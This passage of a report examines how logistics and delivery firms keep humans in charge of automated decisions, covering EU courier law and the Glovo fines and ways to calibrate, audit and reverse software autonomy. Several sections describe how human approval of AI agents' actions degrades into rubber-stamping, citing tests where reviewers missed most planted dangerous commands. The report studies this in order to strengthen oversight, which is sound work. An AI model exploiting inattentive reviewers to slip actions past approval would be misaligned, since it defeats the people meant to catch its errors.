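A human reviewer may still help in court, because an experienced employee who spoke to the carrier's safety manager can give a jury a better explanation of the decision than it would get from a log.

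### Tighter vetting and small carriers

Brokers used to weigh their need for trucks against a fairly small legal risk, because preemption usually ended these lawsuits early. FreightWaves argues that they now have good reason to set stricter cut-offs for safety scores. It links this to C.H. Robinson's email, which immediately moved the carrier to "non-certified status" until its scores improved. FreightWaves bases that link on brokers' incentives, but Capers says C.H. Robinson was improving its vetting well before the ruling. A lawyer quoted by FreightCaviar says brokers are already moving to "whitelist" carriers.

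According to Land Line, the FMCSA's thresholds are 65% for unsafe driving, crashes and driving hours, and 80% for the other categories. The agency uses them to decide which carriers need its attention. Using them as hard limits is much harsher, because a carrier that goes from 64% to 66% would lose all of a broker's business.

Small carriers are especially at risk from such cut-offs because they have few inspections on record. One bad inspection is 25% of the record for a two-truck carrier that has been inspected four times, but only 0.25% for a carrier with 400 inspections. Capers says nearly 90% of carriers have five trucks or fewer, and cites research suggesting that up to 20% of carriers may lose work because nobody knows what standard they have to meet. She doesn't name the research, and C.H. Robinson is lobbying for a law that could reduce its own liability. Having a person review borderline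 carriers would keep some safe ones from being excluded, but each review costs money, and a broker in a hurry may find it cheaper to exclude them.

Insurance will probably add to the pressure. Mondaq's *Freight Brokers And Risk Management In The Post-Montgomery World* (2026) predicts that premiums and settlements will rise, and warns that Canadian brokers who send freight into the United States face the same lawsuits. FreightCaviar reports that an analyst at the research firm TD Cowen downgraded RXO's shares over a likely "wave of lawsuits". Both sources forecast costs, and neither describes a vetting rule that insurers now demand.

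#### Proposals for a national standard

In June 2026, the TIA petitioned the FMCSA to set a federal standard for selecting carriers and to publish its list of high-risk carriers. Software could easily apply the list as a hard limit, and publishing it would settle much of the argument over what brokers can see. A clear standard would also give firms definite rules to program, since neither the ruling nor the FMCSA's existing registration requirement specifies how to automate carrier selection.

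If the standard protected brokers from lawsuits whenever they chose a carrier with a satisfactory rating, Lupus would have passed, but most small carriers would have failed, because more than 90% of authorized carriers have no rating, according to the TIA. A standard based on recent inspections and crashes would cover more carriers and reveal problems sooner, but it would need a fair rule for carriers with few inspections. Under either standard, brokers would have little reason to check anything more, even if a carrier's own emails suggested that its drivers were exhausted. Congress could avoid this by treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care and still letting a plaintiff show that the broker had ignored a specific warning.

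## Glovo and EU law: dispatch decisions about couriers that a human must make or review

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery* leaves brokers free to let software choose a carrier, provided the choice is careful. EU law is stricter about couriers who work through apps. Software may offer a courier an order, but under a 2024 directive only a human may suspend the courier's account. Two decisions by Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, describe in unusual detail how such software works. Both concern Foodinho, which runs the Spanish delivery app Glovo in Italy.

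### How the software scored couriers

Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) followed an inspection in July 2019, when Foodinho had 18,684 couriers. Couriers booked work in one-hour slots. The software gave each of them an "excellence score", and higher scores let couriers book earlier. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) covers a later version, whose weights varied by city.

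| Part of the score | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' feedback | 15% | 33% |
| Restaurants' and shops' feedback | 5% | Not used |
| Work at busy times | 35% | 17% |
| Accepting orders and turning up | 35% | 5%, for turning up only |

In 2019, a courier who took more than 30 seconds to accept an order could lose points. Feedback could lower the score but not raise it. The later version of the score no longer counted refusals directly, but couriers who refused orders made fewer deliveries, which counted for 45% of the score in Florence.

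The later score ran from 0 to 5, and the software rescaled it within each city so that the lowest score became 0 and the highest became 5. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, a courier with 4.2 ended up with 1. Small differences between couriers could therefore decide who worked on Saturday night. New slots opened at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, and in Rome and Milan some slots filled up every day.

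Another algorithm, called Jarvis in 2019, assigned orders within each slot, usually to the courier nearest the pickup point. Foodinho later listed five inputs: the courier's vehicle, the courier's position, the distance to the pickup, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level.

### How couriers lost access

In 2022, Foodinho blocked courier accounts 53,861 times and deactivated 6,369 accounts. The software blocked an account when, for example, a courier was holding too much cash from customers or had an expired document. An employee checked the courier's papers before lifting the block.

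Deactivation was usually permanent. Foodinho emailed the courier about a suspected violation, suspended the account and allowed six days for a reply. If the courier answered, employees decided whether to restore the account.

The 2024 case began after Sebastian Galassi, a courier in Florence, died in a road accident while making a delivery. An employee decided to disable his account so that others couldn't use it, and the system automatically sent him a deactivation message that nobody had checked. Foodinho called the message a mistake and said it had no standard reply for such a situation.

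### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

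Foodinho argued that its decisions weren't solely automated because people set the score's parameters and could correct the results. Garante Privacy rejected the first argument in 2021 because a person who sets the parameters doesn't decide what happens to a particular courier. As for corrections, Foodinho's expert report found 198 manual changes to scores and slots across Italy in seven days, or about 28 a day for more than 36,000 active couriers. Those changes didn't show that people had assigned the original scores.

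To show that people carried out deactivations, the experts searched for records containing an operator's email address. That search left out any deactivations the software had made alone, a flaw that any firm auditing its own reviewers should avoid. Garante Privacy also found almost 40% more deactivations per day than the expert report gave, before counting the blocks.

Under EU data protection guidelines quoted in the 2024 decision, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A company can't avoid Article 22 just by adding an employee who always follows a score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in another party's decision.

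#### Missing safeguards, fines and appeals

Foodinho could rely on the contract exception, so the law didn't require a person to approve every score or order. It broke the law by failing to provide safeguards. Couriers could complain about customer feedback, for instance, but couldn't see which order it concerned, so a courier who received a thumbs-down for a late delivery couldn't show that the restaurant had caused the delay.

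In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It gave the company 60 days to provide human intervention and a way to contest decisions, and ordered regular checks of the algorithms' accuracy. In 2024 it found that Foodinho had made no significant changes and fined the company €5 million. This time it also ordered Foodinho to train its operators and let them ignore the algorithm's output, so that they wouldn't automatically rely on it.

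According to Freshfields' *Italian Supreme Court clarifies guidelines for quantifying GDPR sanctions*, a Milan court annulled the first fine because it exceeded 4% of the company's turnover. Italy's Supreme Court set aside that judgment in September 2023. The fine was about 7.29% of turnover, but the legal maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Supreme Court sent the case back to Milan and confirmed that courts can change the amount of such a fine as well as cancel it.

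### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) prohibits platforms from suspending a courier automatically, which the GDPR allows with the right safeguards. The directive's rules on algorithms apply to both employed and self-employed people who work through digital labour platforms. They cover decisions that software makes or supports, so they still apply if an employee confirms each recommendation.

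| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7 | Platforms may not use certain data, such as couriers' emotional states or private conversations. |
| 8 | Platforms must assess the impact on data protection and ask for couriers' views. |
| 9 | Platforms must tell couriers which decisions the software makes or supports, and the main parameters and their relative importance. |
| 10 | Platforms must oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives. Only a human may restrict, suspend or end an account. |
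| 11 | Couriers can get an explanation and request a review. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. |

Article 10 also requires a human to make any other decision that does equivalent harm, which matters because software can deprive a courier of work without changing their account. Losing one Tuesday afternoon slot because of a low score is probably too small a harm to qualify, but a courier whose score keeps them out of every busy slot for two months could argue that the effect is the same as a suspension.

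The people who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Without that protection, a manager who wants cases closed quickly could punish a reviewer for often restoring accounts.

Under Article 11, a courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that the software makes or supports, and discuss it with a contact person. If the platform suspends a courier or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a review finds that a decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

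If a country missed the December 2, 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, couriers there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. A platform that works in several countries therefore needs to check each country's law before setting its tiers.

### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act treats workplace AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics, evaluates their performance or helps decide whether to end their contracts. Systems on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people.

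Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. For dispatch software, that means a supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the software can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving strangely;
- interpret a courier's score correctly and stay aware of automation bias;
- disregard or reverse a result, or stop the system safely.

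The firm that uses the software must have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee it. Article 14 doesn't require them to approve each assignment, so the software can still act alone while a supervisor monitors it.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. The GDPR and national laws based on the directive apply in the meantime. Some dispatch software may fall outside the Act because a fixed formula written entirely by people isn't necessarily AI. Glovo's weighted score might have been exempt for that reason, but the GDPR still applied to it.

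### Three decisions about one courier

Ana is an imaginary self-employed courier who delivers by bicycle for a platform. How much the software may decide about her without a human depends on the type of decision.

| Decision | Who may make it | What the platform owes Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an order to the nearest courier | Software | An explanation, and human intervention if she asks |
| Rank couriers by past behaviour | Software, unless the ranking does as much harm as a suspension | The same, plus the AI Act's protections from December 2027 if the system is AI |
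| Suspend her for repeated refusals | A person | Written reasons, and a reply within two weeks if she requests a review |

#### Offering an order to the nearest courier

When a restaurant has a pizza ready and Ana, a courier, is 300 metres away, the software can offer her the order without human approval. One order is worth only a few euros to her, but Garante Privacy treated automated order assignment as significant because it increases or reduces couriers' opportunities to work. Ana must therefore be able to challenge how the software assigns orders to her. For example, it might repeatedly fail to offer her orders because it measures distance in a straight line and doesn't account for a footbridge near her usual waiting spot.

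Dispatch software probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act if it considers only a courier's location and vehicle, since neither reveals much about the courier's behaviour or character. If the platform adds the courier's record of accepting orders, the software starts allocating tasks by individual behaviour, and the high-risk rules are much more likely to apply.

#### Ranking couriers by past behaviour

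Ana's score falls after she takes two weeks off for an injury. The ranking is profiling under the GDPR and significantly affects her access to work, so the platform must provide the safeguards that Foodinho lacked. A person must be able to correct her score but doesn't have to approve every day's scores.

However, human intervention in individual cases won't fix a bad formula. In November 2023, a court in Palermo found that three parts of Glovo's score were discriminatory: deliveries completed, work at busy times and missed slots. A parent who can't work on Saturday evenings may have an accurate score and still lose work unfairly. The evaluation that the directive requires every two years should therefore compare groups of couriers as well as check the arithmetic. It makes sense to repeat the comparison whenever the weights change, because two years is a long time to leave a harmful rule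 in place.

#### Suspending a courier for repeated refusals

Ana refuses 12 of 20 orders in a week, and the software recommends suspending her, but an employee has to make the decision. The employee should look at the orders as well as the refusal rate, because nine of the 12 might have been more than eight kilometres away, a long ride on a bicycle. Lowering her maximum distance would then solve the problem without a suspension.

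If a platform suspends a courier on March 1, it must give her written reasons by that day. If she requests a review on March 3, the platform must answer in writing by March 17. But if she normally earns €60 a day, she could lose about €840 in those two weeks, so a platform that wants to be fair should answer sooner or let her work in the meantime.

In Italy, the suspension would be illegal even if an employee had considered it carefully. Italian law bans platforms from excluding couriers, or reducing their opportunities to work, because they refused orders. Foodinho said it didn't deactivate accounts for refusals, but Garante Privacy found "reassignments", Glovo's term for refused or cancelled orders, recorded as a reason for disconnecting couriers. According to training slides, Foodinho also removed a courier's guaranteed slots if the courier had reassigned every order, though this rule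 could vary by city. No autonomy tier makes such a rule acceptable, so the platform should remove it from the software.

### Where the rules differ for employed drivers

The GDPR and the AI Act protect employed drivers as well as self-employed couriers. The directive's ban on automated suspensions also covers both, but only if they work for a digital labour platform. A supermarket that employs drivers and plans their routes with software usually isn't one, so its rules on suspending or dismissing a driver would come from national employment law.

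Platform employees get some extra protection. Platforms must assess the risks their algorithms pose to employees' safety and mental health, and may not use the algorithms in ways that put employees under undue pressure. A delivery target that leads drivers to skip breaks could therefore be unlawful even if the software never suspends anyone. Platforms must also inform and consult employees' representatives about new automated systems or substantial changes to existing ones. Article 11's right to a review doesn't replace national dismissal procedures, which may require a hearing or a warning first.

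An employed driver normally has to carry out assigned deliveries and may be disciplined for refusing them, whereas freedom to refuse is part of what makes a courier self-employed. Punishing refusals may therefore be evidence that a platform's couriers are really employees. Under the directive, national law must presume that couriers are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

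Foodinho already faces this argument. In February 2026, Milan prosecutors had the company placed under judicial control, with an administrator appointed to bring its treatment of couriers into line with the law. Teleborsa's *Caporalato digitale* (2026) reports that the prosecutors accuse Foodinho of exploiting about 40,000 couriers. In August, they said Foodinho should hire its couriers as employees, according to Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026).

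### Speed, cost and reviews in name only

EU law doesn't require people to check each order offer. Platforms object that human decisions are too slow for instant delivery, and for order offers they are right. If people spent one minute checking each of 100,000 offers a day, the platform would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, and much of the food would get cold.

Suspensions are much rarer. If a person spent five minutes on each of Foodinho's 53,861 blocks and half an hour on each of its 6,369 deactivations, a year's cases would take about 7,700 hours. At €25 an hour, that is roughly €192,000, or about €5 for each active courier. The cost is small compared with the €5 million fine or what a wrongly suspended courier can lose.

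Urgent cases are harder. If a thief is using a courier's account to steal orders, they may steal more while the platform waits for approval. The directive makes no exception for emergencies, so a platform needs someone on duty whenever couriers are working. Expiring documents are easier to handle because the software can warn the courier two weeks ahead and send the case to an employee before the expiry date.

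Foodinho also argued that some standard automatic messages were unavoidable because it had signed contracts with 120,857 couriers since 2016. Standard wording saves time and can make a decision easier to understand. But the message has to give the real reason for the decision and explain how to contest it, and an employee should be able to stop the message when it doesn't fit the case.

Workers have the opposite concern, that a platform will employ reviewers who approve whatever the software recommends. One person handling all of Foodinho's blocks and deactivations would have had about 165 cases a day and less than three minutes for each. The directive requires enough staff for effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum time per case. Reviewers may also lack guidance. Garante Privacy found that outside call-centre staff had deactivated couriers, with no evidence that they had received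 instructions on how to do it.

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is a poor measure of how carefully they work. A platform could instead test reviewers with planted mistakes, as a freight firm can test its planners, using made-up cases in which the courier has an obvious defence, such as a hospital record for the day of a missed slot.

Review also does little to help a courier who never receives a formal decision. Lo Spiffero's *Rider sfruttati e caporalato* reports that couriers told investigators they got fewer orders after refusals or delays. Couriers can't easily prove this from their own phones, because they don't see the orders that went to others. The platform can check by comparing the offers made to similar couriers in the same area before and after a refusal.

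Pay can also depend on an algorithm that couriers can't check. *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes Glovo's offer to raise pay from €10 to €14 an hour. Prosecutors objected that software would determine how much of a courier's time counted and would leave out an average of three hours in every ten. Ten hours of work would then earn €98, or €9.80 an hour. The prosecutors asked the judge to reject the company's plan for ending judicial control (*Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario*, Il Post, 2026). Under the directive, couriers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions about their earnings. That explanation should include how the software counts their hours.

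Such an explanation is hard to verify without the records behind it. In a lawsuit brought by four couriers, Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted its data on couriers' shifts, starting in May 2025. LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026) reports that the company was following its privacy officer's instructions and said the data no longer existed because it had abolished its incentive system. The couriers' lawyer called this implausible because the same kind of data had appeared in another case. Privacy law requires companies to delete data they no longer need, but a platform needs the records behind a decision for as long as a courier can challenge it. It could keep them in a restricted archive that dispatchers and the scoring software can't use.

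## Changing the tiers over time: evidence, limited trials and reversal

EU law sets some of the tiers for decisions about couriers. A logistics firm chooses most of its other limits and can change them as the software improves or conditions shift. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Logistics Automation*, describes the procedure Locus recommends, starting with an imaginary firm whose software has rearranged stops without approval for 18 months. A dispatcher there still confirms every tender and rarely changes one, yet nobody has proposed a higher tier for tenders.

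Bhattacharya claims that most firms still run the settings they launched with. Locus, which sells reviews of customers' settings, offers no data for this, so the claim is a vendor's opinion. The explanation for it is more convincing.

### Why launch settings tend to last

Bhattacharya gives four reasons why tiers stay unchanged. Nobody defined what evidence would justify a change. A manager who raises a tier may be blamed for an accident, but nobody is blamed for thousands of needless approvals. Often no one at the meeting has the authority to decide. And raising a tier feels permanent if lowering it again requires a change request or a call to the vendor.

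Settings change faster when none of these obstacles exists. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can turn approval of its actions on or off themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many had switched from approving actions to monitoring them.

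This is only an analogy. At the time of the study, the product had approvals switched on by default, so some users may just have been adjusting it to their taste. Code is also easier to test and undo than an accepted tender. A developer gets the time saved, suffers from many of the mistakes and can restore approval in a second, whereas in a logistics firm those benefits, risks and powers usually belong to different people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

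A tier can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a dispatcher starts approving every request without reading it, the software is acting alone, even if the policy still requires human approval.

### What Locus asks firms to measure

Firms can draw five kinds of evidence from the log of a decision that still needs approval:

- **Agreement rate:** how often people approved the recommendation unchanged, and over how many cases.
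- **Pattern of overrides:** whether they cluster. If most involve one warehouse that closes at noon, the firm should enter the closing time instead of holding back the whole tier.
- **Override correctness:** whether the people who changed a recommendation improved the result.
- **Size of failures:** frequent small errors are easier to accept than rare large ones.
- **Conditions covered:** six months with a real peak are worth more than 18 quiet ones.

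The firm writes down the required numbers before it sees the results, and waits until it has enough decisions to judge, not until a set date. It then agrees on a condition for reversal and raises the autonomy tier in one region, depot, shift or customer class. If the trial goes well, the firm expands it based on the same kind of evidence. Bhattacharya would start with decisions that are frequent and easy to undo, such as the order of stops, and leave accepted tenders, promises to customers and payments until last.

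The procedure requires "numbers, not adjectives" but includes none. A firm can calculate them from the rule for when a review is worth its cost.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the software has made n independent decisions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make the record very surprising. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives

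**p ≈ 3/n,**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean cases, for example, the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

For the $80,000 refrigerated load, dropping a $40 review that catches half of the errors saves money only if the error rate is below 0.1%. Showing that takes about 3,000 clean cases. Bhattacharya contrasts a decision that occurs 40 times a week with one that occurs twice, and the difference is enormous:

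| Decision | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 40 a week | Time at two a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one parcel in a van's round | 25% | 12 | 2 days | 6 weeks |
| New carrier, load worth $8,000 | 1% | 300 | 7.5 weeks | 2.9 years |
| New carrier, load worth $80,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 75 weeks | 29 years |

Even good software may fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the break-even rate, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. One error raises the number of cases required to about 4,700.

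The cases also have to be independent. If the software books ten loads with each new carrier and a bad carrier loses most of its ten, 3,000 loads provide little more evidence than 300 separate choices of carrier.

#### Decisions that never produce enough evidence

A firm that books two such loads a week will replace its trucks, staff and software several times in 29 years. Dropping the two weekly reviews would also save it only $4,160 a year. Permanent human approval is therefore a sensible tier for this decision, and the firm should stop describing it as a stage on the way to full autonomy.

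If the firm still wants to automate the decision, it can reduce the possible loss. Limiting the software to loads worth up to $8,000 cuts the evidence needed by nine-tenths. Monitoring also reduced the average loss in the earlier example, to $24,175, because staff discovered 70% of bad carriers before pickup. At that level, about 900 clean cases would be enough.

Branches can also pool their records. Twenty branches that each make two such bookings a week would collect 3,000 cases in 75 weeks. But if 19 of them ship furniture and one ships frozen food, the combined record provides little evidence about refrigeration. The same problem arises when a vendor offers results from other customers as evidence.

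### Why a good record can mislead

The calculation assumes that the firm would have noticed any errors. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software doesn't show this, because the reviewers may have approved decisions without catching the errors.

#### Approvals that nobody examined

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the gap alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

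An automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Still, the drop within a session is hard to explain unless people had stopped reading.

Attention also seems to fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects declined over the same period. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality, so the agents may have improved. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments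 most.

Inattentive reviewers make the software look better. Suppose it makes 3,000 bookings and 30 of them are wrong. A planner who catches half of the errors overrides 15 bookings, so the agreement rate is 99.5%. If the planner catches only 13.6% of the errors, as the testers did, there are about four overrides and the rate rises to 99.9%. A firm that required 99.8% agreement before raising the tier would therefore raise it in the second case but not the first, even though the software made the same number of errors.

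Bhattacharya recognizes the risk of rubber-stamping but describes approvals that change nothing as "pure friction", which is wrong for costly decisions. With an error rate of 1%, the careful planner leaves 99.5% of bookings unchanged, yet each review of an $80,000 load saves an average of $400 and costs $40. The number of unchanged approvals is useful for finding decisions to investigate, but it doesn't measure waste.

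#### Overrides are not a random sample

Bhattacharya suggests measuring override correctness by comparing the results of overridden and accepted decisions. This can give the wrong answer because people intervene in unusual cases. Suppose a dispatcher accepts 900 routes, of which 4% finish late, and overrides 100, of which 12% finish late. The overrides look harmful, but if the dispatcher changed those routes because of a snowstorm, the software's versions of them might have finished late 20% of the time. The overrides would then have prevented eight late routes.

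The firm needs to know what would have happened without the override. For low-stakes decisions, it can let the software's plan go ahead in a random share of the cases that the dispatcher wanted to change, much as the car-parts retailer did with its merchants. It can't do this with carriers that a reviewer considers unsafe, so it has to rely on a second opinion in those cases.

#### Quiet months and new versions

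A long record may contain very little evidence about the conditions that matter most. If only 60 of 3,000 clean bookings took place in the weeks before Christmas, the upper bound on the error rate for those weeks is 5%, fifty times the break-even rate. The firm could raise the tier from January to October and keep requiring approval during the peak until it has more cases. It could also keep requiring approval during port strikes and storms, which may never provide enough cases to justify a change.

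Updating the model or changing its instructions can also make old evidence unreliable. In the Beer Game, rewording the cost target raised the best model's costs by about 70%. A firm therefore needs to log the version used for each decision and require the vendor to announce changes in advance.

After each software update, a company can run the new version on past cases and compare its choices with the old version's, instead of starting its record from zero. If both versions choose the same carrier in 2,940 of 3,000 cases, staff need to examine only the other 60. The old record remains useful evidence for the decisions that didn't change, though less so if the software also negotiates, because a different first message can lead to a different conversation.

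### Tests that don't depend on the approval log

#### Blind double decisions

The firm picks bookings at random, say one in twenty, and shows a second planner the evidence but not the software's choice. If the planner and the software choose different carriers, an experienced colleague compares the two without knowing which one the software chose. This reveals errors that the regular reviewer approved, and picking at random keeps the firm from studying only the cases that looked strange.

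Three hundred double decisions at $40 each cost $12,000. If the colleague rejects the software's choice in six of them, the software's estimated error rate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 4.3%. That estimate is precise enough for a decision that breaks even at a 10% error rate, but a sample this size can't show that an error rate is below 0.1%. It also can't reveal problems that both planners and the software miss, such as a forged insurance certificate that looks genuine.

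#### Planted cases and long runs of approvals

A firm can plant mistakes to measure how many its planners catch, and it can test the software the same way. It could give the software 200 offers from carriers with expired insurance, a changed bank account or a suspicious email address, and block any tenders that result. The test produces evidence about rare dangers in an afternoon. But it covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, so a clean result is weaker evidence than 200 clean cases from real freight.

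Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. A firm can calculate when a run becomes suspicious. If 1% of bookings are wrong and a planner catches half of them, the planner should override one booking in 200 on average, and the chance of 600 approvals in a row is about 5%. A run that long probably means that the software has improved or the planner has stopped looking. The firm can find out which by planting a few incorrect bookings for the planner to review.

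#### Replaying past days and running in shadow

Replay lets the firm test the software on the worst days it has records for. For example, the firm can feed in the orders, vans and traffic reports from a blizzard in their original sequence, then check the software's decisions against the limits on driving hours, capacity and delivery windows. The test must exclude information that became known only after each decision, or it will be too easy. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each day needs several runs. Bhattacharya describes a similar use of Locus's sandbox, a test environment separate from live operations.

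Replay is much less useful for judging how other people would have reacted. It can show that the software would have chosen a different carrier, but not whether that carrier would have turned up.

In shadow mode, the software makes decisions about current freight without carrying them out. FreightWaves' *Uber Freight CTO* reports that Uber Freight tests newer uses this way. A new truck-routing model runs beside the old system, and the company compares the two before letting the new one act. Uber Freight also built its own benchmarks because general ones predicted performance on its freight poorly. The article doesn't give how much better a new model must perform than the old system.

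Few firms publish such figures. According to FreightCaviar's *3 Million Loads on Autopilot*, which promotes Chain, almost no freight AI vendor explains what it counts as automated or what total it uses to calculate its automation rate. A buyer therefore has to work out its own threshold instead of borrowing another company's.

### A limited trial with a way back

Suppose a broker wants its software to book new carriers for loads worth up to $8,000, where the break-even error rate is 1%. It has 300 cases without an error, so it starts a trial in one region with 40 such loads a week. If the true error rate is 5%, the first 40 bookings have an 87% chance of including at least one error. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 45%. A short trial is therefore likely to expose a high error rate, but a trial without errors is weak evidence that the rate is below break-even.

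Bhattacharya argues that firms should worry less about how confident they are in a change than about how easily they can reverse it. When a condition written down in advance is met, the shift lead should be able to restore human approval with one action. Everyone affected should be able to see whether the software or a person is deciding, and firms should not punish anyone for a reversal.

A firm needs less evidence to let software decide alone if it can easily restore human approval, but only when mistakes show up quickly. A bad sequence of stops on a route is obvious within the hour, but a theft may not come to light until three days after pickup. By then, software that books eight loads a day will have made another 24 bookings, and restoring approval won't bring back the stolen load. When software chooses carriers, the broker therefore needs earlier warnings, such as a driver missing a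 check-in call or a carrier asking to change its bank details.

#### Auditing after promotion

Once the software acts alone, the log no longer contains human judgments, so the firm loses its main source of evidence. The broker could have someone check each of the first 300 bookings the next morning, then a random one in ten, which is four audits a week at 40 bookings a week. If the error rate rises to 5%, there is a 13% chance that ten weeks of these audits will include no errors, even if the auditor would recognize every one. The broker therefore also needs to track complaints, claims and late deliveries, which cover all the bookings.

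#### Automatic demotion

A rule that lowers the tier automatically works even if no manager admits that the trial has gone badly. For example, the software could lose its new authority after two confirmed errors in a batch of 100 bookings. If the true error rate is 0.1%, about one batch in 200 would trigger the rule by chance. At 3%, about four batches in five would trigger it. At 1.5%, fewer than half would, so the broker also needs a limit on errors over a longer period.

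Dai and colleagues recommend responding in stages. When a signal crosses its threshold, the system narrows what the software may do. If the problem persists, it switches to a more conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorize each commitment. The broker could apply this as follows, with illustrative numbers:

| What happens | What the software may still do |
|---|---|
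| Two confirmed errors in 100 bookings | Book new carriers only for loads under $3,000 |
| Another error in the next 100 | Book only carriers with at least 20 completed loads |
| A further error within a month | Prepare bookings for a person to approve |

Claude Code has a published rule of this kind. If its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to manual approvals. The thresholds are easy to understand, but the fallback sends decisions to the same people who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so a lower tier isn't necessarily safer. A broker that restores approval for every load in the busiest week of the year will end up with a queue of unread requests. The first two stages in the table avoid this because the software keeps handling the safer loads.

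#### Two reversals at Amazon

Amazon quickly reversed one attempt to enforce the decisions of its warehouse staffing software, whose recommendations some managers had ignored. Newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of Business Insider's investigation, reports that shortly after a pilot began enforcing the decisions, a warehouse manager asked to have enforcement switched off and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes. An internal plan still aimed for full enforcement during 2026.

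The reversal was as fast as Bhattacharya would want, but it apparently followed a manager's message instead of a condition agreed beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the software had failed or the manager disliked it. According to HuffPost, one supervisor complained that the staffing moves sent packages around the warehouse several times. Amazon could count those packages, and a limit on their number would have been a better trigger for reversal.

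The second case comes from software development at Amazon's online retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports the new approval rule, which followed a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools. Amazon thus reduced the tools' autonomy after the damage had occurred. The company now has to keep engineers from approving changes out of habit and decide what evidence would allow it to drop the requirement.

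### Who should authorize a change

Dropping a $40 review on each of 40 bookings a week saves $83,200 a year. If the saving goes to the operations budget and a lost load comes out of the claims budget, the operations manager will want a higher tier and the claims manager will object. Both positions are sensible given each manager's own budget, but neither manager is weighing the saving against the losses.

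Bhattacharya would give the decision to a named person responsible for both the operational benefit and the commercial risk. In a brokerage, that could be the executive who runs the region and whose budget pays for staff, lost freight and higher insurance premiums. The technical team supplies the evidence but doesn't decide. The vendor shouldn't decide either, because a customer that automates more decisions is a better advertisement for the vendor and harder for a competitor to win over.

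A single budget still leaves out some of the people a change could harm. People on the road bear part of the risk when a broker chooses a carrier carelessly, and a shipper may lose more from a late load than the broker pays in penalties. The person responsible for safety should therefore be able to veto changes to safety limits, and a broker that spends a shipper's money should get the shipper's consent. The law rules out some changes no matter who approves them. For example, a platform covered by the EU directive can't let software suspend couriers, however high the agreement rate.

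Reducing the software's autonomy should take less authority than increasing it. A shift lead who sees a problem should be able to restore the approval requirement immediately, but only the owner should be able to remove it again, after finding the cause. If the software lacked a fact, such as a warehouse's new closing time, a replay may be enough. If it chose a bad carrier and nobody can explain why, the count of clean cases should start again.

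The dispatchers who produce the evidence also have a stake in the outcome. They have a reason to override good recommendations if they expect a higher tier to cost them their jobs, and to approve bad ones if their bosses reward speed. The firm can weaken both motives by promising that dispatchers will spend the hours saved on difficult loads, and by basing promotion to a higher tier on blind double decisions instead of each dispatcher's approvals.

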